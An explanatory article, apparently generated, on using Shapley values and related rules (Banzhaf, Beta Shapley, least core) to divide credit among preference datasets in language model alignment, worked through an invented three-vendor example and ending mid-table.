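# Shapley-value attribution of preference datasets in language model alignment

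## Preference data, alignment training and the question of credit

Shapley-value attribution of preference datasets divides the credit for a language model's behaviour among the collections of judgements that shaped it. Developers use these judgements in the alignment stage, late in training, to turn a model that only continues text into one that gives the kind of answer people prefer. The judgements often come from several suppliers. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for sharing out what a group achieves together. It assigns each supplier's dataset a number, and the numbers add up to the whole improvement.

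Suppose a developer buys three preference datasets, A, B and C, and aligns one model on all of them. On a fixed test the model scores 12 points higher than it did before. Dataset A has 60,000 examples and B has 30,000; both come from general vendors and compare more helpful answers with less helpful ones. Dataset C has only 10,000 examples, all about which requests a model should turn down. The developer now has to decide which contracts to renew, and perhaps how to share a bonus among the vendors, so somebody has to say how many of the 12 points belong to each dataset. (The case and its figures are invented, and the same three datasets serve as the example throughout.)

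### Preference triples and their price

Each entry in all three datasets is a preference triple, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the model to be aligned and asks human labellers which is better. The labellers can be paid annotators or users of a chat product who see two answers side by side. Other language models can also label the pairs. For some prompts, a few lines of code are enough. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of an instruction to answer in lowercase, where a program can check which response complied.

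Comparisons are popular because judging is much easier than writing, so people who couldn't write a good poem can still tell which of two is better. Collecting judgements in bulk is still expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and much of the first batches is discarded while the buyer and vendor settle what they want. The contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data, and very few open models come with their human preference data and the method behind it. Outsiders can therefore rarely check how a dataset affected a model. The developer could in principle, but would first have to define that effect.

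### How preference triples change a model

Here, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over complete responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the model before training on any of the preference datasets. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model against which change is measured during a training run. The two are the same model in a single ordinary run, but they differ when a developer aligns on one dataset after another and updates the reference between runs.

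The measure of change is the log-policy ratio,

$$h(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If training doubles the probability of a response, the response's log-policy ratio is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training halves the probability, the ratio is about −0.69, and if the probability doesn't change, the ratio is zero.

The older way to train a new policy from triples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The influence of economics is visible in the first step, which turns choices into a numerical scale. The developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a quality score $r(x,y)$, so that preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that labellers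 prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the second step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase its expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the explicit reward model is dispensable. The best policy for the second step has a known form:

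$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,h(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt and it cancels. The reward gap is then $\beta$ times the gap in log-policy ratios, so a developer can fit the policy to the triples directly, with the log-policy ratio standing in for the reward.

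Methods that do this are direct alignment algorithms. Write $\Delta=h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)$ for the gap on one triple. The general loss, which training makes as small as it can, is an average over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi;\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[g(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several well-known algorithms differ only in the convex function $g$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the logistic loss and identity preference optimization (IPO) a squared one:

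$$g_{\text{DPO}}(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad g_{\text{IPO}}(z)=(z-1)^2.$$

Take a triple on which training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, so that $\Delta=\log 4\approx1.39$. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss on that triple has gone from 0.693 to about 0.626, and the IPO loss from 1 to about 0.74. Both fall, but they want different things in the long run. The DPO loss keeps falling however large $\Delta$ becomes. The IPO loss reaches zero at $\Delta=1/\beta$, here 10, and rises again beyond it. (Papers scale IPO differently. The original form is $(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$, which matches the one above, up to a constant factor, when $\beta=2\tau$.)

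In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed IPO around that difference. If labellers always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match them only with an infinite reward gap, and the best DPO policy assigns the other response probability zero, however strong the penalty $\beta$. This can happen even when opinion is divided, because if 80% of people would prefer the first response and the dataset records only two or three verdicts, they can easily all agree. IPO avoids the problem by setting a finite target for $\Delta$. *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann, 2025), the central work on Shapley values for preference datasets, used DPO in its first version and IPO in all the experiments of its 2026 revision.

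*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as a regression with a finite target, in which the trained model's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses should equal the reference model's gap plus a constant margin. According to the paper, that margin may be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. If the margin is 10 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 12, a perfectly trained model still favours it by 2. A model can therefore fit a dataset perfectly and still rank the same responses first, so a low training loss is poor evidence that the dataset was worth buying. Valuing the dataset requires a separate test of the finished model. Developers often use a reward model to score responses in this test, and can do so even if they aligned the model without one.

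### Three simple splits that fail

Imagine that the developer could afford to align a fresh copy of the base policy on every selection from A, B and C. Game theory's word for such a selection is a coalition, and the term includes the empty one and the full one. Write $v(S)$ for the points that the model aligned on coalition $S$ gains over the base policy:

| Coalition $S$ | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
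|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

Datasets A and B overlap, since they gain 7 and 5 separately but only 9 together. Dataset C does little alone, because the test rewards answers that are both helpful and safe, but it adds a lot to either A or B. Three obvious rules for dividing credit give the following results.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
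| Share of the 12 points by number of triples | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Score of each dataset alone | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Loss when one dataset is removed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Dividing credit by the number of triples ignores the test. If B's vendor sent every triple twice, B's share would rise from 3.6 to about 5.5 points without any new judgements. Real data can even have negative value. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) valued the patient records of 22 British health centres by how much they improved a model that predicted colon cancer. The Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative, yet a count would have given it more credit for supplying more such records. The paper's tentative explanation for the negative value was that age, the strongest predictor in the whole population, did not separate Nottingham's diagnosed patients from its healthy ones.

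Scoring each dataset alone ignores interactions between datasets. C gets 1 point, although adding it to A raises the score from 7 to 11 and adding it to B raises it from 5 to 11. This method also ignores the overlap between A and B, and its scores add up to 13 when there are only 12 points to share.

The leave-one-out method, which removes one dataset at a time, can undervalue datasets that substitute for each other, although it seems more careful because it starts from the model the developer actually has. Removing either A or B leaves the other in place, so each appears to be worth 1 point, but removing both cuts the gain from 12 points to 1. The method leaves seven of the 12 points unassigned, and the vendors of A and B lose most of their credit. Ghorbani and Zou saw this weakness in practice when they searched for mislabelled training examples by checking the lowest-valued ones first.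 Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well on a logistic regression model, but on the two other models they did about as well as inspecting examples at random.

The Shapley value averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the three datasets could join, so it uses every cell in the table of coalitions, while each of the other rules uses at most a few.

### From games to preference sources

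In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley set out to let players put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, and he showed that only one way of doing so satisfies three simple axioms. He explicitly assumed that utility is objective and can pass from one player to another, that the players cooperate, and that a table of what each coalition can achieve describes the game adequately. The last assumption is somewhat doubtful for datasets, because anything the developer's test does not measure is missing from the table and therefore from the division of credit. The value was still a success among economists, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory.

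Machine learning researchers began applying the Shapley value to data in 2019. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) said that organisations and individuals were increasingly asking, "How much is my data worth?" They had in mind both sharing profits among contributors and determining compensation after data breaches. Ghorbani and Zou named their version Data Shapley. The players were usually single training examples, though whole data sources could also be players, as with the health centres. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that the method was becoming a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

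Shapley values were hard to apply to language models because each cell of the table requires a training run. Three datasets need seven runs, and ten need 1,023. Early work, which Tamine and colleagues survey, mostly used Shapley values to choose examples for fine-tuning, and one approach used values computed with simpler models to save money. In December 2025, Tamine and colleagues applied Shapley values to whole preference datasets, using four sources, and proposed filling in the table from one trained model per source. Their 2026 revision extends this to nine sources and tests how reliable the shortcut is.

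Other methods, with easily confused names, apply the same formula to a language model's input. TokenSHAP and TokenShapley credit the words in a prompt or its accompanying context with shares of the model's output, and a related method credits documents with shares of a summary the model wrote from them. These methods keep the model fixed and vary its input, whereas preference-data valuation varies the training data, so the results can differ completely. A document that was never in the training data can be decisive for a summary, and dataset C can be the reason a model declines a request even when no word of C appears in the prompt.

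### Players, training rule and evaluation task

Ghorbani and Zou argued that a dataset's value depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the performance metric, so it has no universal value. For preference data, the corresponding choices are the players, the training rule and the evaluation task.

The players are the units that receive credit. If the vendors of A and B merged and sold one dataset, the model trained on all the data would be the same, but there would be two players instead of three, and C's share could change. The training rule specifies how to train a model on a coalition's data, including whether to use DPO or IPO, which reference policy to use, and whether to combine the datasets or train on them one after another. The evaluation task gives each model a score. A test containing only requests that a model should refuse would probably make C the most valuable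 of the three, even if the datasets and models stayed the same. A contract that pays vendors by Shapley value therefore has to specify the players, training rule and evaluation task before anyone computes a share.

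## How the Shapley value splits credit and what its axioms promise

A contract that fixes the players, the training rule and the evaluation task leaves one more choice, the arithmetic that turns a table of coalition utilities into one number per dataset. To work through that arithmetic, suppose the developer has replaced the first test with a longer one, on which A and B do equally well. These are the utilities from here on:

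| Coalition $S$ | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The full set still gains 12 points. A and B overlap more than before, since each gains 6 alone but together they gain only 7. C still adds more to either of them (4 points) than it gains alone (2).

### Averaging over joining orders

Suppose we add the datasets one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in score. In the order A, B, C, dataset A raises the score from 0 to 6, B adds 1 point, and C adds 5. The credits can differ in another order, so the Shapley value averages each dataset's credit over all six orders.

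| Joining order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 25/6 | 25/6 | 11/3 |

A and B therefore get about 4.17 points each and C about 3.67. Every row adds up to 12, so the averages do too.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used the same random ordering to put the definition into a form convenient for calculation. The orders are imaginary, so nobody has to train on the datasets in sequence. The calculation needs only the table of eight scores.

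With $n$ sources, write $P_i^\pi$ for the set of sources that come before source $i$ in the order $\pi$. The Shapley value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\big].$$

Many orders repeat the same comparison. C joins a model that already has A and B in two of the six, and adds 5 points both times. Collecting the repeats gives the more common form of the formula, in which $N$ is the set of all sources:

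$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the sources after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. With three datasets, the weight is 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular other dataset, and 1/3 for joining last. C's Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{5}{3}=\tfrac{11}{3}$.

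A source is equally likely to land in any position, so each coalition size carries the same total weight, however many coalitions of that size there are. With more sources, the weights on individual coalitions become very uneven. With nine, 70 different groups of four can precede a given source, and they share a weight of one ninth. The single comparison between the base policy and the model trained on that source alone also has a weight of one ninth. An error in the score of that single-source model therefore moves the source's value 70 times as much as an equal error in the score of one five-source model that includes it.

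A Shapley value is also an average. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) warns against assuming that a piece of data contributes its value to every coalition. A's value is 4.17, but A adds anywhere from 1 point, when it joins after B, to 8 points, when it joins after C. A developer who already owns B and is considering buying A needs to know that A would add 1 point, which its Shapley value doesn't show.

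### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders looks reasonable, but so do other averages. The usual argument for this one is that no other rule meets four conditions at once. In the form that *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) gives for data valuation, they are:

- Efficiency: $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
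- Null player: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Additivity: $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$ for any two utilities $v$ and $w$ on the same sources.

(Shapley's 1953 version had three axioms because one of them did the work of both efficiency and the null-player condition.)

These conditions determine a single rule. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls this result surprising because only the null-player axiom hints at marginal contributions. The proof is fairly easy if it starts with a simple game in which a coalition scores $c$ points if it contains every member of a team $T$, and zero otherwise. Sources outside the team never change the score, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Team members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to $c$, so each member gets $c/|T|$.

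Any table of utilities can be written as a sum of such team games in exactly one way. A single dataset's game is worth that dataset's score, and a larger coalition's game is worth the coalition's score minus the worths of all the smaller teams inside it. In the running example, A is worth 6, B 6 and C 2. The pair A, B scores 7, but A and B add up to 12 separately, so the pair's game is worth −5. The pairs A, C and B, C are worth +2 each. These six worths add up to 13 and the full set scores 12, so the team of three is worth −1.

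Additivity now completes the argument, since each dataset's value must be the sum of its shares:

$$\phi_A=6-\tfrac{5}{2}+\tfrac{2}{2}-\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{25}{6},\qquad \phi_C=2+\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{2}{2}-\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{11}{3}.$$

This calculation gives the same numbers as the joining orders, without using any order. It also shows that the overlap between A and B reduces the credit of each by 2.5 points, and that C gains one point from each of its two partnerships.

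According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley first proved this theorem for superadditive games, in which two groups with no members in common never score less together than the sum of their separate scores. Datasets A and B score 7 together, but their separate scores sum to 12, which raises one doubt about whether the theorem applies to datasets. However, the argument above doesn't use superadditivity, and Serrano states the theorem for transferable-utility games in general.

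The other doubt is that the axioms concern a rule for all possible games, while a developer has only one and may see no reason to care how the rule treats the others. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely removes this doubt by showing that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting the given game's subgames, meaning the same table of values restricted to fewer players.

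Serrano thinks additivity has the least moral content of the four axioms and calls it a mathematical property that simplifies the computation. He therefore presents Shapley's theorem alongside a 1985 result by H. P. Young, who dropped additivity and the null-player axiom and instead required that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same payoff in both. The Shapley value is again the only one that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. A vendor may find Young's condition easier to accept than additivity, because a change in somebody else's dataset can then affect the vendor's credit only if it changes what the vendor's own data adds.

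### What the axioms mean for contributors

The efficiency axiom lets a developer treat Shapley values as shares of a total, because it makes them sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025), the retitled revision of the central paper, defines $v(\emptyset)$ as the score of the base model before preference alignment. If the three datasets raise a model's score from 70 points to 82, their vendors divide the 12-point gain. The maker of the base model gets no share, although the datasets could not have produced any gain without a model to train.

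Adding the developer to the game as a fourth player changes the shares a great deal. Shapley's 1967 paper analyses a similar game, in which a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants supply the labour. No crop can be grown without the land, and the landlord's value is the average crop over every number of labourers from none to all. The same calculation applies to a developer whose base model is indispensable. Coalitions of zero, one, two and three datasets score 0, 4.67, 9 and 12 points on average, so the developer's value is the average of these four figures, about 6.42, and the three vendors share the remaining 5.58. The divisions with and without the developer both satisfy efficiency, so that axiom does not determine whether the developer belongs in the game.

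Symmetry gives A and B equal values because they are interchangeable in this table, where each gains 6 points alone and 10 together with C. But A has twice as many preference triples as B, so if each judgement cost the same to collect, A's vendor spent twice as much for the same credit. The axiom requires equal credit for equal effect on the test, regardless of size or effort. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* points out that datasets with equal credit are not necessarily interchangeable, since quite different patterns of contribution can have the same average.

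Some critics object to treating all orders alike when the work has a real order. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes Asymmetric Data Shapley for pipelines in which one group supplies raw data and later groups supply derived data or services. It averages only over orders that respect the pipeline, so suppliers of raw data get what they would get in a game without the later groups. In one of the paper's cases, the ordinary Shapley value gives the raw-data group only half of the total surplus. If C were by nature an add-on to A and B, only the orders A, B, C and B, A, C would count, and the split would be 3.5, 3.5 and 5. C would go from the lowest value to the highest, so a vendor has good reason to ask who decided which contributions come later. The order also needs a basis other than the developer's training schedule, because the developer can change that schedule.

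The null-player and additivity axioms are easiest to see together. Suppose that the developer's score is the sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

On helpfulness, C is a null player because adding it to any combination of the other datasets leaves the score unchanged. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, and A and B get 3.5 each. On safety, the values are 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 11/3 for C. Adding the two sets of values gives 25/6, 25/6 and 11/3 again, as additivity requires.

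A developer who tested only helpfulness would therefore give C no credit, whatever it did for safety. However, a source isn't a null player just because it adds nothing to one or even several combinations of sources. A and B don't improve safety, either alone or together, but both earn some safety credit because each increases the safety gain from C.

Additivity also lets the developer change priorities without recomputing each source's separate values. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) gives helpfulness and harmlessness as an example of two criteria that a developer might want to balance. If helpfulness has weight $\nu$ and safety has weight $1-\nu$, a source's value is the same weighted average of its two separate values. In the running example, C overtakes A and B once the weight on helpfulness falls below 6/13, or about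 0.46. Jia and colleagues noted this advantage for data that serves several applications, since each application's share can be calculated separately and then added. The combined score must be a sum for this to work. If an answer counted only when it passed both a helpfulness check and a safety check, the developer couldn't calculate the combined values from the separate ones.

### Semivalues and other ways to weight the table

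Dropping efficiency and keeping the other three axioms (along with a requirement that helpful data never get a negative value) opens up a whole family of rules, the semivalues. All of them average marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight each coalition size gets. Write $\Delta_k(i)$ for what source $i$ adds on average to coalitions of $k$ other sources. A semivalue is then

$$\psi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}w_k\,\Delta_k(i),\qquad w_k\ge0,\quad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k=1.$$

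For A, and equally for B, the three averages are 6 alone, 4.5 with one other dataset and 2 with both. For C they are 2, 4 and 5. Because A's contribution shrinks in company while C's grows, the weights matter a lot:

| Rule | Weights for 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 12.25 |
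| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 2.73 | 13.40 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

C gets about half as much credit as A under this version of Beta Shapley, but two and a half times as much under leave-one-out. All four rules satisfy symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, so those three axioms don't determine which of the two datasets gets more credit.

Beta Shapley has two adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and weights

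$$w_k=\binom{n-1}{k}\frac{\mathrm{B}(k+\beta,\;n-1-k+\alpha)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Shapley value, and the popular choice (4, 1) favours small coalitions. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes the purpose as reducing variance and making data valuation more robust. This makes good sense for single training examples, because adding one example to thousands changes the score so little that noise can swamp the difference. The case is weaker for whole preference datasets, which can have large effects even when they join last, as C does here.

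The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight, whatever its size. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) gives the condition that replaces efficiency: if two players merge, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. A and B together have 8.5 Banzhaf points, and a merged dataset AB would also get 8.5, the average of 7 (joining first) and 10 (joining after C). The Shapley value lacks this property, which matters when vendors can choose whether to merge or split.

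Scaling the Banzhaf values down so that they add up to 12 gives about 4.163, 4.163 and 3.673, so close to the Shapley values that the difference hardly matters here. The scaled rule is efficient, symmetric and gives null players nothing, but it can't also be additive, because the uniqueness theorem shows that only the Shapley value has all four properties.

Weber raised an older objection to the unscaled version in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, arguing that the Banzhaf value attributes incompatible beliefs to the players about how coalitions form. Read as probabilities, the Banzhaf weights in the table give each of the three datasets a 1/4 chance of joining first. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because some dataset has to be first. Under Beta Shapley (4, 1) they add up to 2, and under leave-one-out all three datasets are certain to join last. The Shapley weights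 give consistent probabilities. Weber was concerned with voting games, and a developer who only wants to rank datasets may not care whether the weights correspond to a possible joining process. The objection has more force when the values are supposed to divide a fixed sum.

Leave-one-out also has advantages. It needs only one extra evaluation per player and ignores small coalitions, on which the training procedure may not make much sense (Diehl and Wilson, 2025, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*). Its ranking also stays the same if the developer replaces the score with any increasing function of it. The leave-one-out values of 2, 2 and 5 are the right numbers for a developer deciding which single contract to drop, but they don't fully divide the 12 points because they add up to only 9.

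### Groups that could do better alone

None of the axioms guarantees that a vendor or group of vendors gets as much credit as its data would earn alone. The Shapley value gives A and C a combined 7.83 points, but a model trained only on their data gains 10. A's share is 4.17 points, but a model trained only on A's data gains 6. If A, or A and C together, could collect these gains without the other vendors, they would have a reason to leave.

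The core is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason. A division $x$ belongs to it if the shares add up to $v(N)$ and

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)\quad\text{for every coalition }S.$$

In the running example the core is empty, because A needs at least 6 points and B and C together need at least 10, but there are only 12 to divide. Olga Bondareva and Shapley separately proved a general test for this in the 1960s. Each coalition is given a weight, so that the weights of the coalitions containing any one player add up to 1. The core is non-empty exactly when no such weighted sum of scores exceeds $v(N)$. In the example, a weight of 1 on A and 1 on the pair B, C gives a sum of 16, which exceeds 12.

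Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, think that machine learning researchers settled on the Shapley value too quickly. For games like this one, they recommend the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall of any group, meaning the amount by which the group's credit falls below what it achieves alone. The shortfalls of A and of B and C together always add up to 4 points, so at least one of them must be 2 or more. Only giving each dataset 4 points keeps every shortfall to 2 or less. The largest shortfall under the Shapley value is 2.17, so the two rules nearly agree in this example.

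Part of Yan and Procaccia's argument is that if valuations are supposed to be plausible market prices, groups should receive what they could earn elsewhere. They also cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people in market settings divided money, while the Shapley value had weaker support. They see no need for additivity, because a developer who cares about the whole test set can define one game on it from the start. A version of the least core that picks the most equal division satisfies the other three axioms.

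However, core divisions can be very harsh. In another of Shapley's 1967 examples, traders own single gloves, and a left and a right glove are worth a dollar together but nothing separately. If one trader owns a left glove and two own right gloves, the core gives the left glove's owner the whole dollar, because either of the others is replaceable. The Shapley value gives that owner two thirds of the dollar and the others one sixth each. A similar case in preference data would be one indispensable safety dataset and two interchangeable helpfulness datasets. Core prices would pay the two helpfulness vendors nothing, although the model needs one of their datasets. Leave-one-out gives the same split as the core.

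The least core also faces a practical objection. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments and concluded that estimates of the least core from sampled coalitions are so sensitive to the machine learning problem that the method is difficult to apply. This problem matters less with a handful of datasets. Nine sources form only 511 non-empty coalitions, and once their scores are known, a standard linear program finds the least core without sampling.

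A more basic problem is that vendors couldn't collect $v(S)$ by leaving. Shapley defined $v(S)$ as what a coalition can guarantee itself, whatever the other players do. The 10 points of A and C don't meet that definition, because they depend on the developer's base model, training run and test. The two vendors couldn't take those points to a competitor. They might license the same data to one, but unless a contract forbids it, they could do that without leaving. Han and colleagues likewise treat data as players that form the full coalition by default.

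Serrano describes a bargaining procedure due to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. A randomly drawn party proposes a division, which stands if everyone accepts. If anyone refuses, then in the simplest version the proposer leaves with nothing and the others start again. Suppose A proposes. If B and C refused, they would bargain over their 10 points. Since B could fall back on 6 and C on 2, they would expect 7 and 3, so A must offer them those amounts and keeps 2. When B proposes, A gets 7 by the same reasoning. When C proposes, A and B get 3.5 each and C keeps 5. A's average is $(2+7+3.5)/3=25/6$, its Shapley value, and C's is $(3+3+5)/3=11/3$.

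These vendors would expect to receive their Shapley values if a party whose offer fails gets nothing. The core instead assumes that any group can leave and keep the score it achieves on its own. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for preference data attached to one developer's model.

### Whether the axioms amount to fairness

Defenders of the Shapley value often call it the fair division. Serrano's intuition is that those who contribute more to the groups they belong to should be paid more. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* is more exact. It says that axioms such as symmetry and additivity ensure "equitability", meaning that each piece of data has a value in proportion to its actual contribution. It treats efficiency as desirable but not generally one of the equitability axioms. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are also equitable in this sense,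 so calling a division fair on these grounds does not single out the Shapley values of 4.17, 4.17 and 3.67.

Diehl and Wilson accept the theorem but not the conclusion, arguing that the axioms secure certain kinds of equity within a given game but do little to establish whether the game itself is fair. To define the game, someone has to decide how to score a model and how a model would have been trained on less data, and several answers may be equally reasonable. In the running example, squaring every score leaves the eight models in the same order but moves C from the lowest Shapley value to the highest. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) raises a related concern about pricing and auditing, that the design of the validation data can systematically distort who gets credit.

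*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* contains the most useful reply. In it, Tamine and colleagues report independently observing the same sensitivity, but they don't think it is a reason to reject the whole method. If a developer has a definite goal, such as a chosen balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, that goal is the only sensible utility. If several measures are equally defensible, the developer can check how much the ranking of the data changes between them, and trust the values only if the ranking is fairly stable.

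That answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the charge of unfairness. A ranking can be stable under every test the developer considers reasonable and still leave out what one vendor was hired to improve. Diehl and Wilson themselves require that the people affected agree on how to define and score the counterfactual models. If the three vendors have accepted the table, the axioms protect them against favouritism in the arithmetic, so A's vendor can't claim extra credit for having sent more triples, and the developer can't keep back part of the 12 points. But proving that the Shapley value is unique won't answer the complaint of C's vendor if that vendor never accepted a test with so few safety prompts.

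## Deciding who counts as one contributor

The table of scores for A, B and C has eight entries because the developer treats each dataset as one player. The developer could instead treat each of the 100,000 comparisons as a player, or each annotator, which would give a few hundred players. If the vendors of A and B merged, there would be only two players. The merged dataset's Shapley value would be 8.5, compared with a total of 8.33 for A and B as separate players. C's value would fall from 3.67 to 3.5, even though C had not changed.

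### From single comparisons to companies

A single comparison is the smallest possible unit. It stays the same whoever owns it, so vendors can't change it by reorganising their businesses. Shapley values at this level can also help identify individual labelling mistakes. But one comparison in 100,000 changes a model so little that its effect is probably hard to tell from noise.

Counting each annotator as one contributor is sensible for questions about labour, such as who labels carelessly or whose tastes the model has learned. The developer then needs vendors to disclose who labelled what. If a program or another language model chose the preferred response, somebody has to decide whether to credit its maker or the firm that ran it.

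Tamine and colleagues treat each whole dataset as one player, which matches how developers buy preference data. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, likewise call group-level valuation a natural choice where owners contribute data in batches, and note that it is much faster to compute. However, the vendor decides what goes into each delivery, and so what counts as one dataset. In the market that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) designed in *A Marketplace for Data*, a seller with several data streams counts as several sellers.

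Companies are the obvious unit for payment because they sign the contracts and receive the money. *Rethinking Data Value* separates valuation from payment by assigning a value to each unit and giving a participant who owns several units the sum. The paper requires that leaving a unit out make sense as a counterfactual, but otherwise treats the boundary between units as a design choice. A firm that augments other people's data could be credited for its output, its service or both, as long as nothing is counted twice.

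The way records are grouped into contributors can reverse a ranking. Lee and colleagues valued the records of 442 diabetes patients by how much they helped a model predict the progress of the disease. They grouped the patients in seven ways, using sex, age and body mass index, computed a Shapley value for each group, and added up the values within each age band. With the same records and model throughout, young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked first under at least one grouping.

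### When splitting pays

A vendor can exploit this. Suppose $s$ units of similar data have a utility of $1-2^{-s}$, so the first unit adds 0.5, the next 0.25, then 0.125 and 0.0625. If two owners hold two units each, their combined data has a utility of 0.9375, and each owner has a Shapley value of 0.469.

The second owner now splits into two firms with one unit each. The first owner's data adds 0.75 when it joins first, 0.375 when it joins second and 0.1875 when it joins last. These three positions are equally likely, so the first owner's value is their average, 0.4375, and the two firms share the rest.

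| Players | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
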